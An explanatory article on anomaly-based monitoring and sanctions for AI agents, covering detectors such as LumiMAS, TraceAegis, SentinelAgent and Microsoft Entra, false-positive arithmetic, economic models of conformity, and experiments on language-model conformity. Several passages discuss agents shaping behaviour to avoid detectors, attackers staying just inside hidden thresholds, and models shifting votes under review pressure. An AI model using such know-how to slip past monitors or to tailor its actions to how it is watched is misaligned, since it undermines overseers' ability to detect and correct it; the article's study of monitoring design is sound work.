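# Does punishing statistical outliers make AI agents conform?

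## What are anomaly-based sanctions, and which AI agents face them?

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that carries out a task by planning steps, calling software tools and often handing work to other agents. Companies that run many agents cannot read everything the agents do, so some use statistical monitoring, in which software learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. An anomaly-based sanction is a penalty that follows from such a flag, where the operator fines, demotes, restricts or removes an agent because its behaviour is statistically unusual, without having shown that it broke a rule. These penalties can stop harmful agents, but they might also push honest agents to copy the majority, and agents that all copy each other could end up making the same mistakes.

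A small experiment shows how an agent can be flagged while doing nothing wrong. In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on recorded runs of a trip planner, a set of three cooperating agents that write a seven-day travel itinerary. They then gave the agents a new tool for checking the weather. Checking the forecast is a sensible step in planning a trip, and nobody had forbidden it, but the share of harmless runs wrongly flagged rose from 25% to 89%. Rewording one agent's job description without changing its meaning raised the rate from 25% to only 27%. Solomon and colleagues did not check whether the itineraries improved, so it is a guess that the new behavior was better as well as unusual. The detector only raises alerts, so the trip planner was not punished. If each alert had triggered an automatic block, about nine in ten harmless runs would have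 been blocked.

An agent in that position is an honest outlier, meaning it behaves unusually without breaking a rule or intending harm. Its anomaly score measures how far its behaviour is from a reference, such as its peers' behaviour or its own past behaviour. The false positive rate is the share of honest agents that a detector wrongly flags. The 25% and 89% above are false positive rates, but counted over runs instead of agents. Conformity means a change in an agent's answer or action towards what others do.

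### Detection, proof and penalty

Writers on agent monitoring often fail to distinguish three acts. Detecting an anomaly means finding statistically that one run is unlike the others. Proving a violation requires a rule and evidence that the agent broke it. Imposing a penalty is a decision by whoever controls the agent's access, money or continued operation.

The trip planner's alarms correctly flagged runs with a weather tool as unusual, since they differed from the runs the detector was trained on. The mistake is to assume that an unusual run is faulty.

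A detector that compares agents with each other can miss a fault that most of them share. When Solomon and colleagues tested their detector on agents that answered questions with stereotypes, it caught about 65% of the biased runs and wrongly flagged 33% of the clean ones. They suspect that the bias comes from the model's training data, which would make biased and unbiased runs look alike.

Even an agent that matches a known attack pattern may be doing nothing wrong. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* analyses data from the security company's monitoring software for Windows. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex install software and troubleshoot failures by trying alternative approaches, and the monitoring engine cannot distinguish some of this from an intruder's activity. The Hacker News (2026) gives examples from the seven days in June 2026 that the analysis covers: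 decrypting browser credentials, listing the contents of the Windows credential store, and writing to the startup folder. Often the source was a developer's assistant doing ordinary work. The alarms came from rules written with human attackers in mind, not from outlier scores, so the analysis gives no false positive rate for anomaly detectors. Anomaly detectors probably have the same problem, though, because an agent that tries another method when the usual one fails will sometimes pick one that looks suspicious.

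### How a detector arrives at a flag

Every anomaly detector starts from a baseline, a description of normal behaviour. The simplest baseline is the agent's peers. Take some quantity for each agent, say the number of tool calls it makes per task, and write *x* for one agent's value, *m* for the median of the group and *d* for the typical distance of group members from that median. The anomaly score is then

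*s* = |*x* − *m*| / *d*

If the median is 10 calls and the typical distance from it is 4, an agent that makes 30 calls scores 5. The detector flags the agent if the operator has set the threshold at 3. The score is the same whether or not the 20 extra calls were useful.

Solomon and colleagues compared their own method with a check that resembles peer comparison. They had each agent repeat its task three or five more times and accepted the original answer if it agreed with the majority of the repeats. The check caught 83% to 84% of hallucinations (answers containing invented content), but it also flagged 46% to 47% of the sound answers. Disagreement with the majority was therefore a weak sign of error in this test, although copies of one agent are peers only in a loose sense.

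LumiMAS builds its baseline for each application from more than 2,000 simulated runs without faults. It records 35 quantities for each agent's part in a run, including running time, the amount of text processed, tool failures and the number of distinct tools. It also converts the agents' text into numerical vectors. LumiMAS trains autoencoders on these records, which are neural networks that compress an input into a short code and then reconstruct the input from it. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, measured as the average squared difference between the original record and the reconstructed one. Because the networks are trained only on normal runs, they reconstruct unusual runs less accurately. The number of distinct tools is one of the inputs, so it is not very surprising that a weather tool disrupted the scores.

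An anomaly score has no consequences until someone picks a threshold for acting on it. Solomon and colleagues picked the one with the best F1 score, which balances the share of failures caught against the share of flags that are correct. They measured it on 200 runs, half of which contained failures. Failures would be far rarer in most real deployments, so a threshold tuned on an even split will usually produce more false alarms than one tuned on the true mix.

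With that threshold, LumiMAS wrongly flagged 26.7% of fault-free runs on average and caught 76.8% of the failures. The false positive rate ranged widely, from 6% where attackers had planted instructions on a web page to 65% where they had poisoned an agent's document store. It also varied by application. In a separate test with misinformation slipped into the user's request, the detector wrongly flagged 1% of a story-writing system's runs and 38% of a trip planner's. A second stage, in which a language model reads each flagged log and may declare it harmless, cut the false positive rate by about 60% on average. This check takes little effort and removes many of the mistakes, which is a reason not to base penalties on the raw score.

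*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) also builds on past behaviour, but it uses only records of which tools the agent called, in what order, and with what inputs and results. One test case is a clinic agent that reads a patient's description of symptoms, finds the right department and fetches its checklist. The software works out from past runs which calls come before others and which can happen in either order. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, it counts as normal to fetch either the orthopaedics or the psychiatry checklist first. A language model then condenses the records into rules, for instance that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

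This design uses two pass-or-fail checks, without a sliding score. A new run fails at once, for novelty alone, if any of its sequences of calls has not occurred before. If every sequence is familiar, the software compares the circumstances with the rules. For example, it raises an alarm if a patient with foot pain is on the way to the ear, nose and throat department.

Liu and colleagues report precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of anomalies caught) but no false positive rate. Their accuracy figures are consistent with a test set of 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. If they used that split, the false positive rate was between 3% and 8% for the two best-performing language models, and between 1% and 36% across all five. The choice of model inside the detector can therefore greatly affect how often an honest agent is wrongly flagged.

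In a staged attack at a technology company, TraceAegis also detected 132 of 140 tampered sequences. In one of them, the attackers had swapped the last two steps of a security review, so the agent wrote its report before running the verification. An honest agent that swapped those steps for a good reason would presumably fail the same check.

Baselines can also describe which agents and tools normally communicate. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents agents and tools as nodes in a graph, and the messages and tool calls between them as edges. A language model first reads the agents' job descriptions and predicts which routes through the graph normal work will take. He and colleagues rejected treating every other route as a possible attack because it "would cause high false positives". Instead, their system looks for routes that resemble known attack patterns, which security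 experts review, and tests individual agents and messages for signs of manipulation. This is closer to checking rules than to scoring how unusual activity is.

Unusual agents still come under more suspicion in this scheme. When a route looks suspicious, SentinelAgent repeats its tests at a stricter setting, so an agent on that route can fail a test it would otherwise have passed. If the stricter tests find nothing, a human decides. In tests by He and colleagues, the system caught the attacks they staged on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose agent system. They report no false positive rate, and two demonstrations could not have produced a meaningful one.

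The three systems respond differently after flagging an anomaly. LumiMAS sends an alert with a guess at the type and source of the fault. TraceAegis marks the run for further investigation. Only SentinelAgent intervenes. It can rewrite content, and in the Magentic-One test it cut off the affected path. He et al. also mention resetting agents and restricting their capabilities as remedies, but they test neither.

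### Why most flagged agents may be honest

Whether a 5% false positive rate is tolerable depends on how many agents are harmful. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 agents, of which 10 are harmful, and has a detector that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 9 | about 50 | about 59 |
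| Not flagged | 1 | about 940 | about 941 |

Of the 59 or so flagged agents, about 50 are honest, roughly 85%. In general, if a share *p* of the agents is harmful, the detector catches a share *r* of those, and its false positive rate is *f*, then the honest share of the flagged agents is

*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *rp*]

For the flagged group to be even half harmful in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. Almost none of the measured rates above are that low. Put LumiMAS's average figures into the formula, still with 1% of agents harmful, and 97% of those flagged are honest. With the best rate implied for the two stronger models in TraceAegis, about 3%, it is still around three in four. (Both systems judge runs, and carrying their figures over to agents is only an illustration.)

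Detection is still useful. In the example, a flag raises the chance that an agent is harmful from 1% to about 15%. That is ample reason for someone to look at the logs, but removing the agent without that review would be hard to justify.

The false alarms are also unevenly distributed. An honest agent that works in the common way may never be flagged, while one with a steady but unusual method can be flagged nearly every time. An average of 5% can therefore mean close to zero for most agents and something like the weather tool's 89% for a few. If false alarms were random, each honest agent would have a 5% chance of one at every check, and about 64% of honest agents would have had at least one after 20 checks.

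### Where operators already attach a penalty

The clearest deployed example is Microsoft Entra, a service that manages the accounts through which people and software reach a company's data. Its protection for AI agents sets a baseline of an agent's normal activity, watches for anomalies and marks the agent as risky when it behaves suspiciously. Microsoft's listed signals include access to resources outside the agent's normal pattern, a spike in sign-ins and failed access attempts. An administrator's confirmation that the agent is compromised also counts as a signal, though it is not an anomaly. Entra uses these signals to rate the agent's risk as low, medium or high, and a Microsoft-managed policy automatically blocks high-risk agents.

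The block is a security measure meant to stop an attacker who has taken over an agent. It works as an anomaly-based sanction whenever the statistical signals alone trigger it. Microsoft describes the agents that its policy template blocks as "potentially compromised", and the policy doesn't require confirmation that they are. An honest agent that starts using a new database for a good reason could lose its access before anyone investigates.

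Coverage is only partial. Microsoft labels this access control for agents a preview, and the service grants agents' requests for access by default unless the customer has a blocking policy in force. The risk detections also run offline, after the event. Other penalties in this literature, such as the resets and capability limits that He and colleagues mention, are still only suggestions. Fines for an agent's distance from the median of its peers' reports go further, because the deviation itself determines the fine. A mechanism that acts on reports of rule violations is not an anomaly-based sanction.

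### How a sanction could change a population

If operators penalise flagged agents, the population can become more alike in three ways, only one of which requires an agent to anticipate the penalty.

Removal is the most mechanical sanction. Suppose 100 of the 990 honest agents in the earlier example use an unusual method, and the detector flags 40 of them and 10 of the other 890, which keeps the overall false positive rate at about 5%. If the operator removes every flagged agent and repeats the exercise at the same rates, about 22 of the unusual agents and 860 of the others remain after three rounds. The unusual agents' share of the honest population falls from 10% to between 2% and 3%. The group has become more uniform because agents that differed were removed, but no agent has changed its behaviour, so strictly speaking this is not conformity.

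Training changes the next version of an agent. A developer might subtract reward for each flag, or fine-tune a model on its own successful runs, leaving out flagged ones as a precaution. Either way, the new version learns to avoid whatever set off the detector, and it can learn this without any representation of a detector or a penalty. Solomon and colleagues recommend retraining their detector periodically as applications change, so it would eventually treat the weather tool as normal. But if an operator retrains it only on runs that passed, the weather tool will never enter the baseline.

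Anticipation is the route that most resembles human conformity. The agent knows or guesses that unusual behaviour is penalised, and chooses the usual course for that reason. A language-model agent could learn this from its instructions or from a record of earlier penalties. It would also need some idea of what the detector compares it with. Entra's baseline is the agent's own normal activity, so the safe course is to keep behaving as it has before. An agent that suddenly began to copy its neighbours would look more suspicious. Copying the majority protects an agent only when the detector compares it with the majority. The two baselines become the same when an operator runs many copies of one agent and pools their records, because each copy is then compared with the past behaviour of all the copies.

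All three routes are inferences from how the systems work. Solomon, Liu, He and their colleagues measured or demonstrated what their detectors catch, but did not check whether being flagged changed the agents' later behavior.

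## When does a penalty for standing out make imitation the best choice?

An agent that expects a penalty for unusual behaviour faces two costs. If it gives up its preferred method it does its task less well, and if it keeps the method it may have to pay. The simplest model puts both costs into one formula. Write θ for the action that suits the agent's task best, *a* for the action it takes and *m* for the average action of its group. The agent picks *a* to minimise

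(*a* − θ)² + λ(*a* − *m*)²

The first part is the loss from doing the task in a less suitable way. The second is the penalty for distance from the group, and λ is its weight relative to the task. Economists use the same trade-off to study social norms. For instance, *From Peer Pressure to Biased Norms* models people with different tastes who also gain from coordinating with each other.

At the minimum the derivative is zero, so 2(*a* − θ) + 2λ(*a* − *m*) = 0, which gives

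*a* = (θ + λ*m*) / (1 + λ)

The agent's best choice is therefore a weighted average of its own best action and the group's average. In the earlier example, one agent makes 30 tool calls where the others typically make 10. If 30 calls is best for its task, it will make 20 when λ is 1 and 12 when λ is 9.

Averaging the formula over the whole group shows that *m* equals the average of the agents' best actions, so the penalty doesn't change the average action. It pulls each agent in to a distance of (θ − *m*)/(1 + λ) from that average, which shrinks the spread of actions by a factor of 1 + λ. With λ = 1, the spread halves. An agent whose best action is twice as far from the average moves twice as far and has four times the squared loss on the task, so most of the loss falls on the most unusual agents.

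This version keeps the scale of the penalty fixed, whereas an anomaly score divides distance by the typical distance in the group. When agents move closer together, the same absolute distance earns a higher score. Suppose the operator keeps updating the spread and penalises the squared score. Measure actions in units where the agents' best actions have a standard deviation of 1, and write *D* for the current standard deviation of what they do. The effective weight of the penalty is now λ/*D*², so the next spread is 1/(1 + λ/*D*²), and it stops changing only when

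*D*² − *D* + λ = 0

This equation has no solution if λ is above 0.25. When λ is 0.25, the spread settles at 50% of its original size, compared with 80% under a fixed scale. When λ is 0.3, a fixed scale would still leave 77% of the spread, but an updated scale shrinks it towards zero over successive rounds.

### A limit that moves with current behaviour

The detectors described earlier mostly flag whatever lies beyond a threshold and ignore the rest. The next calculation illustrates how such a threshold could behave, but nobody has measured this in AI agents. Suppose the agents' best actions follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The operator flags any action more than 2 standard deviations from the average, and re-estimates the standard deviation from what the agents currently do. Re-estimating is plausible, since Solomon and colleagues advise retraining their detector periodically.

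About 4.6% of the agents would prefer to be outside the first limit. If they know where it is and move just inside, the standard deviation drops to 0.96σ and the next limit falls at 1.92σ. A few more agents are now outside and have to move. The limit soon settles near 1.90σ, and the group has lost only about 5% of its spread.

The result is very different if the agents are unsure of the limit and keep a safety margin, or if the operator removes them.

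| Response to a limit of 2 standard deviations | Outermost remaining action | Remaining spread | Agents affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents move just inside it | 1.90σ | 0.95σ | 6% moved |
| Agents stay within 1.5 standard deviations | 1.19σ | 0.79σ | 23% moved |
| Agents stay within 1 standard deviation | shrinks towards zero | shrinks towards zero | nearly all, eventually |
| Operator removes those outside | 1.45σ | 0.73σ | 15% removed |

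In the 1.5 case, the operator's own limit drifts down to 1.59σ, although its rule is still "2 standard deviations". Nearly a quarter of the agents have given up their best action, five times as many as were outside the limit at the start.

If agents must stay within one standard deviation of the average to avoid a penalty, their actions keep moving closer together. Once no action is further than some distance *c* from the average, the standard deviation is smaller than *c*, so the agents at that distance have to move in again. The standard deviation falls to 0.72 of its original value after one round, 0.48 after three and 0.24 after ten. With any margin wider than one standard deviation, the spread eventually reaches a stable level.

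Removal narrows the group much more than well-informed adjustment does, because an agent that moves to the edge still adds to the measured spread. The critical limit for removal is √3, or about 1.73, standard deviations. A flat distribution cut off at distance *c* from its centre has a standard deviation of *c*/√3, and a bell-shaped one cut off at the same distance has a smaller one. With any limit below √3, each new cutoff falls inside the last, and the band shrinks to zero. This assumes that the operator doesn't replace the removed agents with new ones as varied as the originals.

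These results also depend heavily on how the operator measures the spread. The standard deviation is sensitive to extremes. The median distance from the median, scaled to match the standard deviation, doesn't change when the outer agents move inwards, because half the group is still further out than that distance. With this measure, the limit stays at 2σ in all three cases where agents adjust. Removing agents still narrows the group, but only to about 1.85σ, with 6% of the agents gone. The collapse to zero is therefore a risk of one common way of setting thresholds, and an operator can avoid it fairly easily.

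### Why an uncertain limit matters so much

The table takes the safety margin as given. Legal theory has an explanation of why a rational actor would keep one. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, considered people and firms that must decide how to behave before they know where a court will draw the line, as with a duty to take "reasonable care". Let *x* be the level of some activity, *B*(*x*) the actor's benefit and *L*(*x*) the cost to others. *F*(*x*) is the probability that the limit turns out to lie below *x*. If an actor over the limit must pay for all the harm, its expected gain is *B*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*(*x*). At the socially best level *x*\*, its gain from going slightly further is

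[1 − *F*(*x*\*)]*L*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*)*L*(*x*\*)

where a prime marks a rate of change. The first term is positive, because the actor might escape liability and leave others with the extra harm, and it tempts the actor to go too far. The second term is negative, because each step further raises the chance of paying the whole bill. If it is the larger one, the actor stops short of *x*\*, which Calfee and Craswell call overcompliance. They show that this can happen even when courts err equally in both directions.

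Overcompliance requires a penalty that jumps at the limit. If the penalty covered only the harm above what the limit allowed, a slight violation would bring almost no penalty. The second term would then vanish, and uncertainty could only encourage actors to go too far. Calfee and Craswell also find that when the penalty jumps, risk aversion strengthens the incentive to overcomply.

An automatic block is a fixed penalty, since an agent just over the threshold loses the same access as one far beyond it. The nearest case in the legal model is a constant fine *K*, for which the gain from going slightly further is *L*′(*x*\*) − *KF*′(*x*\*). An honest outlier's unusual action typically harms nobody, so *L*′ is zero and the gain is just −*KF*′(*x*\*). Whenever more unusual behaviour makes a block more likely, the honest agent therefore does better by stopping short of the action that would otherwise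 be best. Calfee and Craswell's uncertain actors could be too cautious or not cautious enough, but a harmless actor can only be too cautious.

Suppose an agent's best action lies 1.8σ from the average, the limit is fixed at 2σ, and a block would cause the agent the same loss as working a full σ away from its best action. If the agent knows the limit, it stays at 1.8σ. If it instead estimates the limit at 2σ with a standard deviation of 0.25σ, its expected loss is lowest at about 1.59σ. If the standard deviation is 0.5σ and a block causes four times the loss, it retreats to about 1.26σ. The agent was never over the limit, but its caution narrows the range of behaviour from which the operator would calculate the next limit.

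Agents will usually be uncertain about the limit. LumiMAS combines so many measurements that an agent could hardly work out in advance what score a new method will get. Operators also have a reason to hide their thresholds, because an attacker who knows the limit can stay just inside it. That secrecy has a drawback if honest agents respond by staying further from the limit. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) summarises a related result, that more legal uncertainty harms firms when larger deviations are more likely to draw enforcement. Anomaly detectors are likewise designed to be more likely to flag larger deviations.

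### Penalties that depend on what others infer

In the models so far, the penalty applies to the action itself. Much of the economic theory of conformity instead assumes that observers use an action to infer something they cannot see.

*A Theory of Conformity* (Bernheim, 1994) models people with different, hidden tastes who care both about following those tastes and about status, which depends on what others believe their tastes to be. If status matters little, people with different tastes choose different actions, but if it matters enough, many of them adopt one rigid standard of behaviour even though they would all prefer something else. The quadratic model produces no such standard, because everyone moves only part of the way towards conformity and stays distinct.

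Once everyone with moderate tastes has adopted the standard, observers assume that anyone who departs from it even slightly has extreme tastes. A small departure therefore loses a person a lot of status, which keeps the standard in place. This sudden loss resembles the jump that Calfee and Craswell found in legal penalties, although no written rule creates it. People whose tastes are extreme still deviate, because the standard is too far from what they want.

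Suspicion of unusual agents could build up in the same way. Suppose that nine in ten of the 50 or so honest agents flagged in the earlier example switch to common methods and the 9 harmful ones do not. That leaves about 5 honest agents and 9 harmful ones, so the chance that a flagged agent is harmful rises from 15% to 64%. The operator then has more reason to treat flagged agents harshly, which gives the remaining honest outliers more reason to switch too.

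The assumption that harmful agents carry on as before is doubtful. *A Theory of Hypocrisy* builds on Bernheim's framework and derives conditions under which the types that society most despises behave like the ones it most reveres, while others do not. An attacker who takes over an agent and keeps to its usual pattern would be imitating in this way. When harmful agents do this, ordinary behaviour is weaker evidence of honesty, and being flagged as an outlier is weaker evidence of harm.

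Private information makes the honest agent's position worse. *Conformity Concerns* (Orzach, 2024) models people who imitate their peers both to adapt to facts that affect everyone and to fit in with what their peers prefer. At first they know neither the facts nor the preferences, and they learn about both from earlier decisions. Someone who acts on good private information can then look like someone with deviant preferences, so the desire to fit in discourages useful departures as well as other departures. Each further decision also makes public beliefs more precise, which strengthens the desire to conform. The trip planner that checked the weather would be in this position if its operator couldn't tell whether the agent had found a better method or an attacker had taken it over.

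Observers may also use actions to judge competence. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers sometimes copy each other's investments and ignore substantial private information to protect their reputations. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest, and each gets a private signal about whether the investment will be profitable. Only smart managers get informative signals, but nobody, including the managers, knows who is smart. Employers judge the managers' ability from their decisions and the eventual profit, and the managers care only about that judgment.

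Scharfstein and Stein assumed that smart managers tend to receive the same signal, even when it is wrong. If the second manager contradicts the first, the market therefore suspects that one or both are dumb. The second manager can avoid this suspicion by copying the first. Being wrong together damages a manager's reputation less than being wrong alone, since two smart managers could have received the same misleading signal.

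Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that the shared signals are unnecessary except in a special case. In an illustrative example that fits their equations, half of the managers are smart and get the right signal 80% of the time, while the others get it 50% of the time. All signals are independent, and before anyone gets one, the investment has a 60% chance of paying off. The first manager gets a good signal and invests. The second gets a bad signal, which cancels out the first manager's good one and leaves the chance at 60%.

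The market assumes that managers follow their signals. It rates a manager's chance of being smart at 62% if the manager's choice turns out right and 29% if it turns out wrong. The second manager therefore expects a rating of 48% from investing and 42% from declining, so it invests against its own signal. The first manager acts on its own signal, because a bad signal would have cut the chance of success to 45% and made declining the better choice.

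The second manager here cares only about how the choice will look, whereas people in an information cascade copy because earlier choices seem to be better evidence than their own. The rules of peer-based scoring may create a similar incentive to the manager's, because they reward or fine an agent by how closely its report agrees with other agents' reports.

Unlike these models, *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation* (Zwiebel, 1995) explains why managers would reject an innovation that is plainly better than the industry standard. The market has to infer each manager's ability by comparing results. Managers who use the standard method share good and bad luck, so comparing them filters much of it out. A manager who innovates has no such close benchmark, so the market judges that manager's ability less accurately. Zwiebel adds that pay drops abruptly when performance is low, as it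 does when a firm dismisses a manager.

A reasonably good manager would pass an accurate assessment but might be fired by mistake after a noisy one, so it stays with the standard method. A very good manager is safe either way and can innovate. A very poor one expects to fail an accurate assessment and may innovate because the noise gives it a chance of passing. The most unusual choices are hard to interpret because they come from both the best and the worst managers.

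In Zwiebel's model, innovation is at a disadvantage because evaluators know more about the common method, even though nobody dislikes innovation. Anomaly detectors also have more information about common behavior. An agent that follows a familiar path can be compared with many earlier runs, while one that tries a new sequence of calls has no comparable runs and fails TraceAegis's first check. If a capable agent cared about the assessment and knew how the detector worked, it might avoid a better method for this reason alone.

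### When standing out remains the better choice

All of this is theory, and most of it is about people. The conclusions weaken or disappear unless certain conditions hold, the first of which concerns the size of the penalty. Under the smooth quadratic penalty, even a small λ moves everyone a little, but a small penalty for crossing a threshold affects hardly anyone. If the limit is known and fixed at 2σ, and being blocked is as bad for an agent as acting 0.2σ away from its best action, only agents whose best actions lie between 2σ and 2.2σ gain by moving inside. They make up less than 2% of the group. Nearly 3% are further out and do better by staying there and being blocked. If being blocked is as bad as acting a full σ away, almost all of them move inside too.

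The agents that keep deviating despite a moderate penalty are those for which the common method works worst. Some will be honest agents with unusual tasks, and others may be attackers with a lot to gain. The penalty can therefore suppress small, harmless differences while leaving the most serious threats in place.

Large gains from deviating have a similar effect. If the task matters nine times as much to the agent as the penalty does, the agent moves only a tenth of the way to the average under the quadratic formula. *Three Essays on the Economics of Corporate Governance* (2020), a doctoral thesis, provides some evidence of this among executives. It finds that US firms between 1992 and 2016 herded less in their investments where company shares made up more of the chief executive's pay. A chief executive with shares gets part of the profit when an unusual decision succeeds. An AI agent has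 no comparable stake unless its developer rewards it for results.

Even people whose reputations depend on their forecasts do not always herd. Ottaviani and Sørensen refer to findings that security analysts' prediction errors are correlated, which could come from copying or from reading the same news. Zitzewitz, in *Essays in organizational economics*, devised a way to measure whether forecasters give too little or too much weight to their private information, and found that analysts do not herd. Perhaps they gain enough from being noticed to offset the risk of being wrong alone. The finding doesn't refute the reputational models, which allow for people who deviate, but it shows that a concern for reputation is not enough to predict conformity.

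A detector that responds only to harm removes the second part of the quadratic formula, so a harmless agent's best choice is again θ. In practice, the penalty for difference can return if the detector wrongly flags unusual actions as harmful more often than common ones, which gives an honest agent a reason to avoid them. Extra scrutiny of unusual agents, as in SentinelAgent, has the same effect.

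If the operator instead compares an agent with its own past, as Microsoft Entra does, then *m* in the formula becomes the agent's previous action. The agent still moves only part of the way towards its best action at each step, but the remaining gap shrinks towards zero. With λ = 1, the gap halves at each step, so an eighth of it is left after three steps. A smooth penalty of this kind slows adaptation without making agents alike, but a hard block could stop an agent on its first large step.

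An agent that does not anticipate the penalty will choose θ however heavy the penalty is. The operator can still remove the agent, and the developer can train its successor differently. If the training reward is the quadratic formula with its sign reversed, successful training leads the next version to the same compromise. Bernheim and Exley, in *Understanding conformity*, similarly distinguish theories in which people with fixed tastes adjust to what others will think from theories in which social influence changes the tastes themselves. Bernheim's 1994 model holds tastes fixed. Retraining resembles a change of taste, so it may be harder to reverse, because removing the penalty later would not by itself restore the old preference.

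Agents can also converge without a penalty. Rasmusen (1992) explains managers' caution by arguing that it can be rational to reject some innovations that look better if managers can measure their value only with error. The same reasoning also leads to the formula for a quadratic penalty. Suppose an agent has only a noisy estimate of its best action and knows that the best actions in its group are normally distributed around *m*. Its most accurate guess is (estimate + λ*m*)/(1 + λ), where λ is now the variance of its errors divided by the variance of the agents' true best actions. If the two variances are equal, λ is 1 and the agent moves halfway to the average, as it would under a penalty of the same weight.

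Informational conformity means following others because their choices seem to carry evidence about what is correct. An agent that moves towards the group to escape a sanction shows normative conformity, which means following others to gain approval or avoid disapproval, regardless of what it believes is correct. Both can halve the spread of a group's behaviour, so we cannot tell from the spread alone which one caused it. To separate them, an experiment would have to change the penalty while holding constant what the agents know about one another's choices.

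## Do AI agents conform more when they are judged or rewarded for agreement?

An experiment at the University of Tokyo comes close to that design. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had each of six language models vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. Neither fruit is the right answer, so the other voters' opinions are little evidence for either choice. Each model read that it was one of 20 people at a meeting, that the majority would decide, and that it privately preferred one of the fruits. It then read the opinions of a few colleagues, who all preferred the other fruit, and cast its vote.

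The conformity rate is the share of votes that went to the colleagues' choice. Bito et al. ran every condition 120 times for each number of colleagues. They also swapped the fruits and averaged the results, so that a general preference for bananas wouldn't look like conformity. They varied the stakes by changing a sentence of the prompt and kept the colleagues' opinions the same.

| Condition | Prompt with more pressure or information | Prompt with less | Models that conformed more |
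|---|---|---|---|
| Named ballot | Everyone can see who voted for what | The ballot is secret | 4 of 6 |
| Performance review | The vote will count in the model's review | The vote will not count | 5 of 6 |
| Continuing relationship | The colleagues are regular teammates | The model will not work with them again | 4 of 6 |
| Informed colleagues | They have seen the room and noted its colours and lighting | They have not seen the room | 5 of 6 |

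The review and relationship conditions were added to a named ballot. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to the named ballot alone, but its conformity rose substantially when the vote counted in a performance review. Llama 3.1 8B didn't react to any condition, even when its colleagues had seen the room. Llama 3.1 70B already voted with the colleagues every time under a named ballot, so no further pressure could raise its rate. Yet it is one of the five models that conformed more with a review than without one. If both results are right, the sentence that ruled out a review must have lowered its rate. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from telling a model that its vote doesn't matter.

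Of the four conditions, the performance review most resembles an anomaly-based sanction, because the model learns that someone will judge its vote. Nothing in the prompt indicates that the reviewer values agreement, but most models still moved towards their colleagues' opinions. This suggests that a vague prospect of assessment can be enough to make models conform. The motive may not have been purely normative, because a review implies that a vote can be good or bad, and a model could also take its colleagues' opinions as evidence of what the reviewer would prefer.

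The size of these effects is hard to generalise from. Five of the six models ran at a temperature of 0 or 0.1. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and at such low settings a model gives almost the same response each time it receives the same prompt. Running it 120 times therefore mostly confirms how it responds to that one prompt, and the published prompts all concern the same two fruits. The review was also only a sentence in the prompt, so nothing happened to a model after it voted.

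Models also followed some speakers more than others. Bito and colleagues invented a record of past meetings in which many participants had backed one speaker. Four of the six models followed that speaker more readily than a speaker who was absent from the record. When a new speaker wore a shirt of the same colour as the influential speaker's, three models followed the new speaker more and one followed them less. An agent under pressure to fit in may therefore follow a prominent individual, whereas the quadratic model of conformity assumes that everyone moves towards the group's average.

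### Do the two kinds of conformity differ inside a model?

If normative and informational conformity are distinct processes, they might leave different traces in a model's internal calculations. Bito and colleagues looked for these in Llama 3.1 70B. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. Write *h*₁ for the numbers at one layer just before the model begins its answer, when the prompt contains a given sentence, and *h*₀ for the numbers when it contains the opposite sentence. The difference

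Δ*h* = *h*₁ − *h*₀

shows in which direction the sentence pushed the model's internal state. Bito and colleagues calculated one such difference for the named and secret ballots and another for the informed and uninformed colleagues. They then compared the two by their cosine similarity:

cos = (Δ*h*ₙ · Δ*h*ᵢ) / (|Δ*h*ₙ| |Δ*h*ᵢ|)

Here *n* stands for the ballot and *i* for the information. The result is 1 if both sentences push the model in the same direction, 0 if the directions are at right angles, and negative if they partly oppose each other. It was negative up to about layer 25 and rose quickly only in the last five layers. Bito and colleagues attribute this rise to the two cases sharing the final steps of producing an output.

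The finding is consistent with two mechanisms, but it is weak evidence for them. One pair of sentences is about ballots and the other is about whether people have seen a room, so the two pairs would probably shift a model's internal state in different directions even if conformity played no part. To show that these directions affect votes, an experimenter would have to alter them and see whether the votes changed. Llama 3.1 70B is also poorly suited to this analysis because it conformed every time under the named ballot, which leaves no independent votes for comparison. Bito and colleagues say the analysis is still under way.

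### What happens when models earn a reward for matching?

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) told models what would be rewarded, whereas a performance review leaves them to guess what the reviewer wants. The study gave 16 language models and 301 people 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet. In the "picking" version, any valid answer was acceptable. In the "coordination" version, participants earned a reward only if they gave the same answer as an unseen partner, and in the "divergence" version, only if they gave a different one. People could earn a real dollar, but the models were only told there would be a reward.

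The outcome is the agreement rate, which is the probability that two randomly chosen participants give the same answer. If a set of *N* answers contains answer *r* a total of *n*ᵣ times, the agreement rate is

*A* = Σ *n*ᵣ(*n*ᵣ − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

where the sum runs over all the different answers. For instance, a model that names Paris 30 times and London 20 times in 50 tries agrees with itself 51% of the time. Ballestero and colleagues put each question to each model 50 times in each version.

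A monoculture is a population whose members decide in nearly the same way, whether because they share models or because they imitate each other. Ballestero and colleagues divide it into two parts. Primary monoculture is how similar agents are in the picking version, where they have no reason to match. Strategic monoculture is how much agents adjust that similarity when they have an incentive to.

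| Who answered | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

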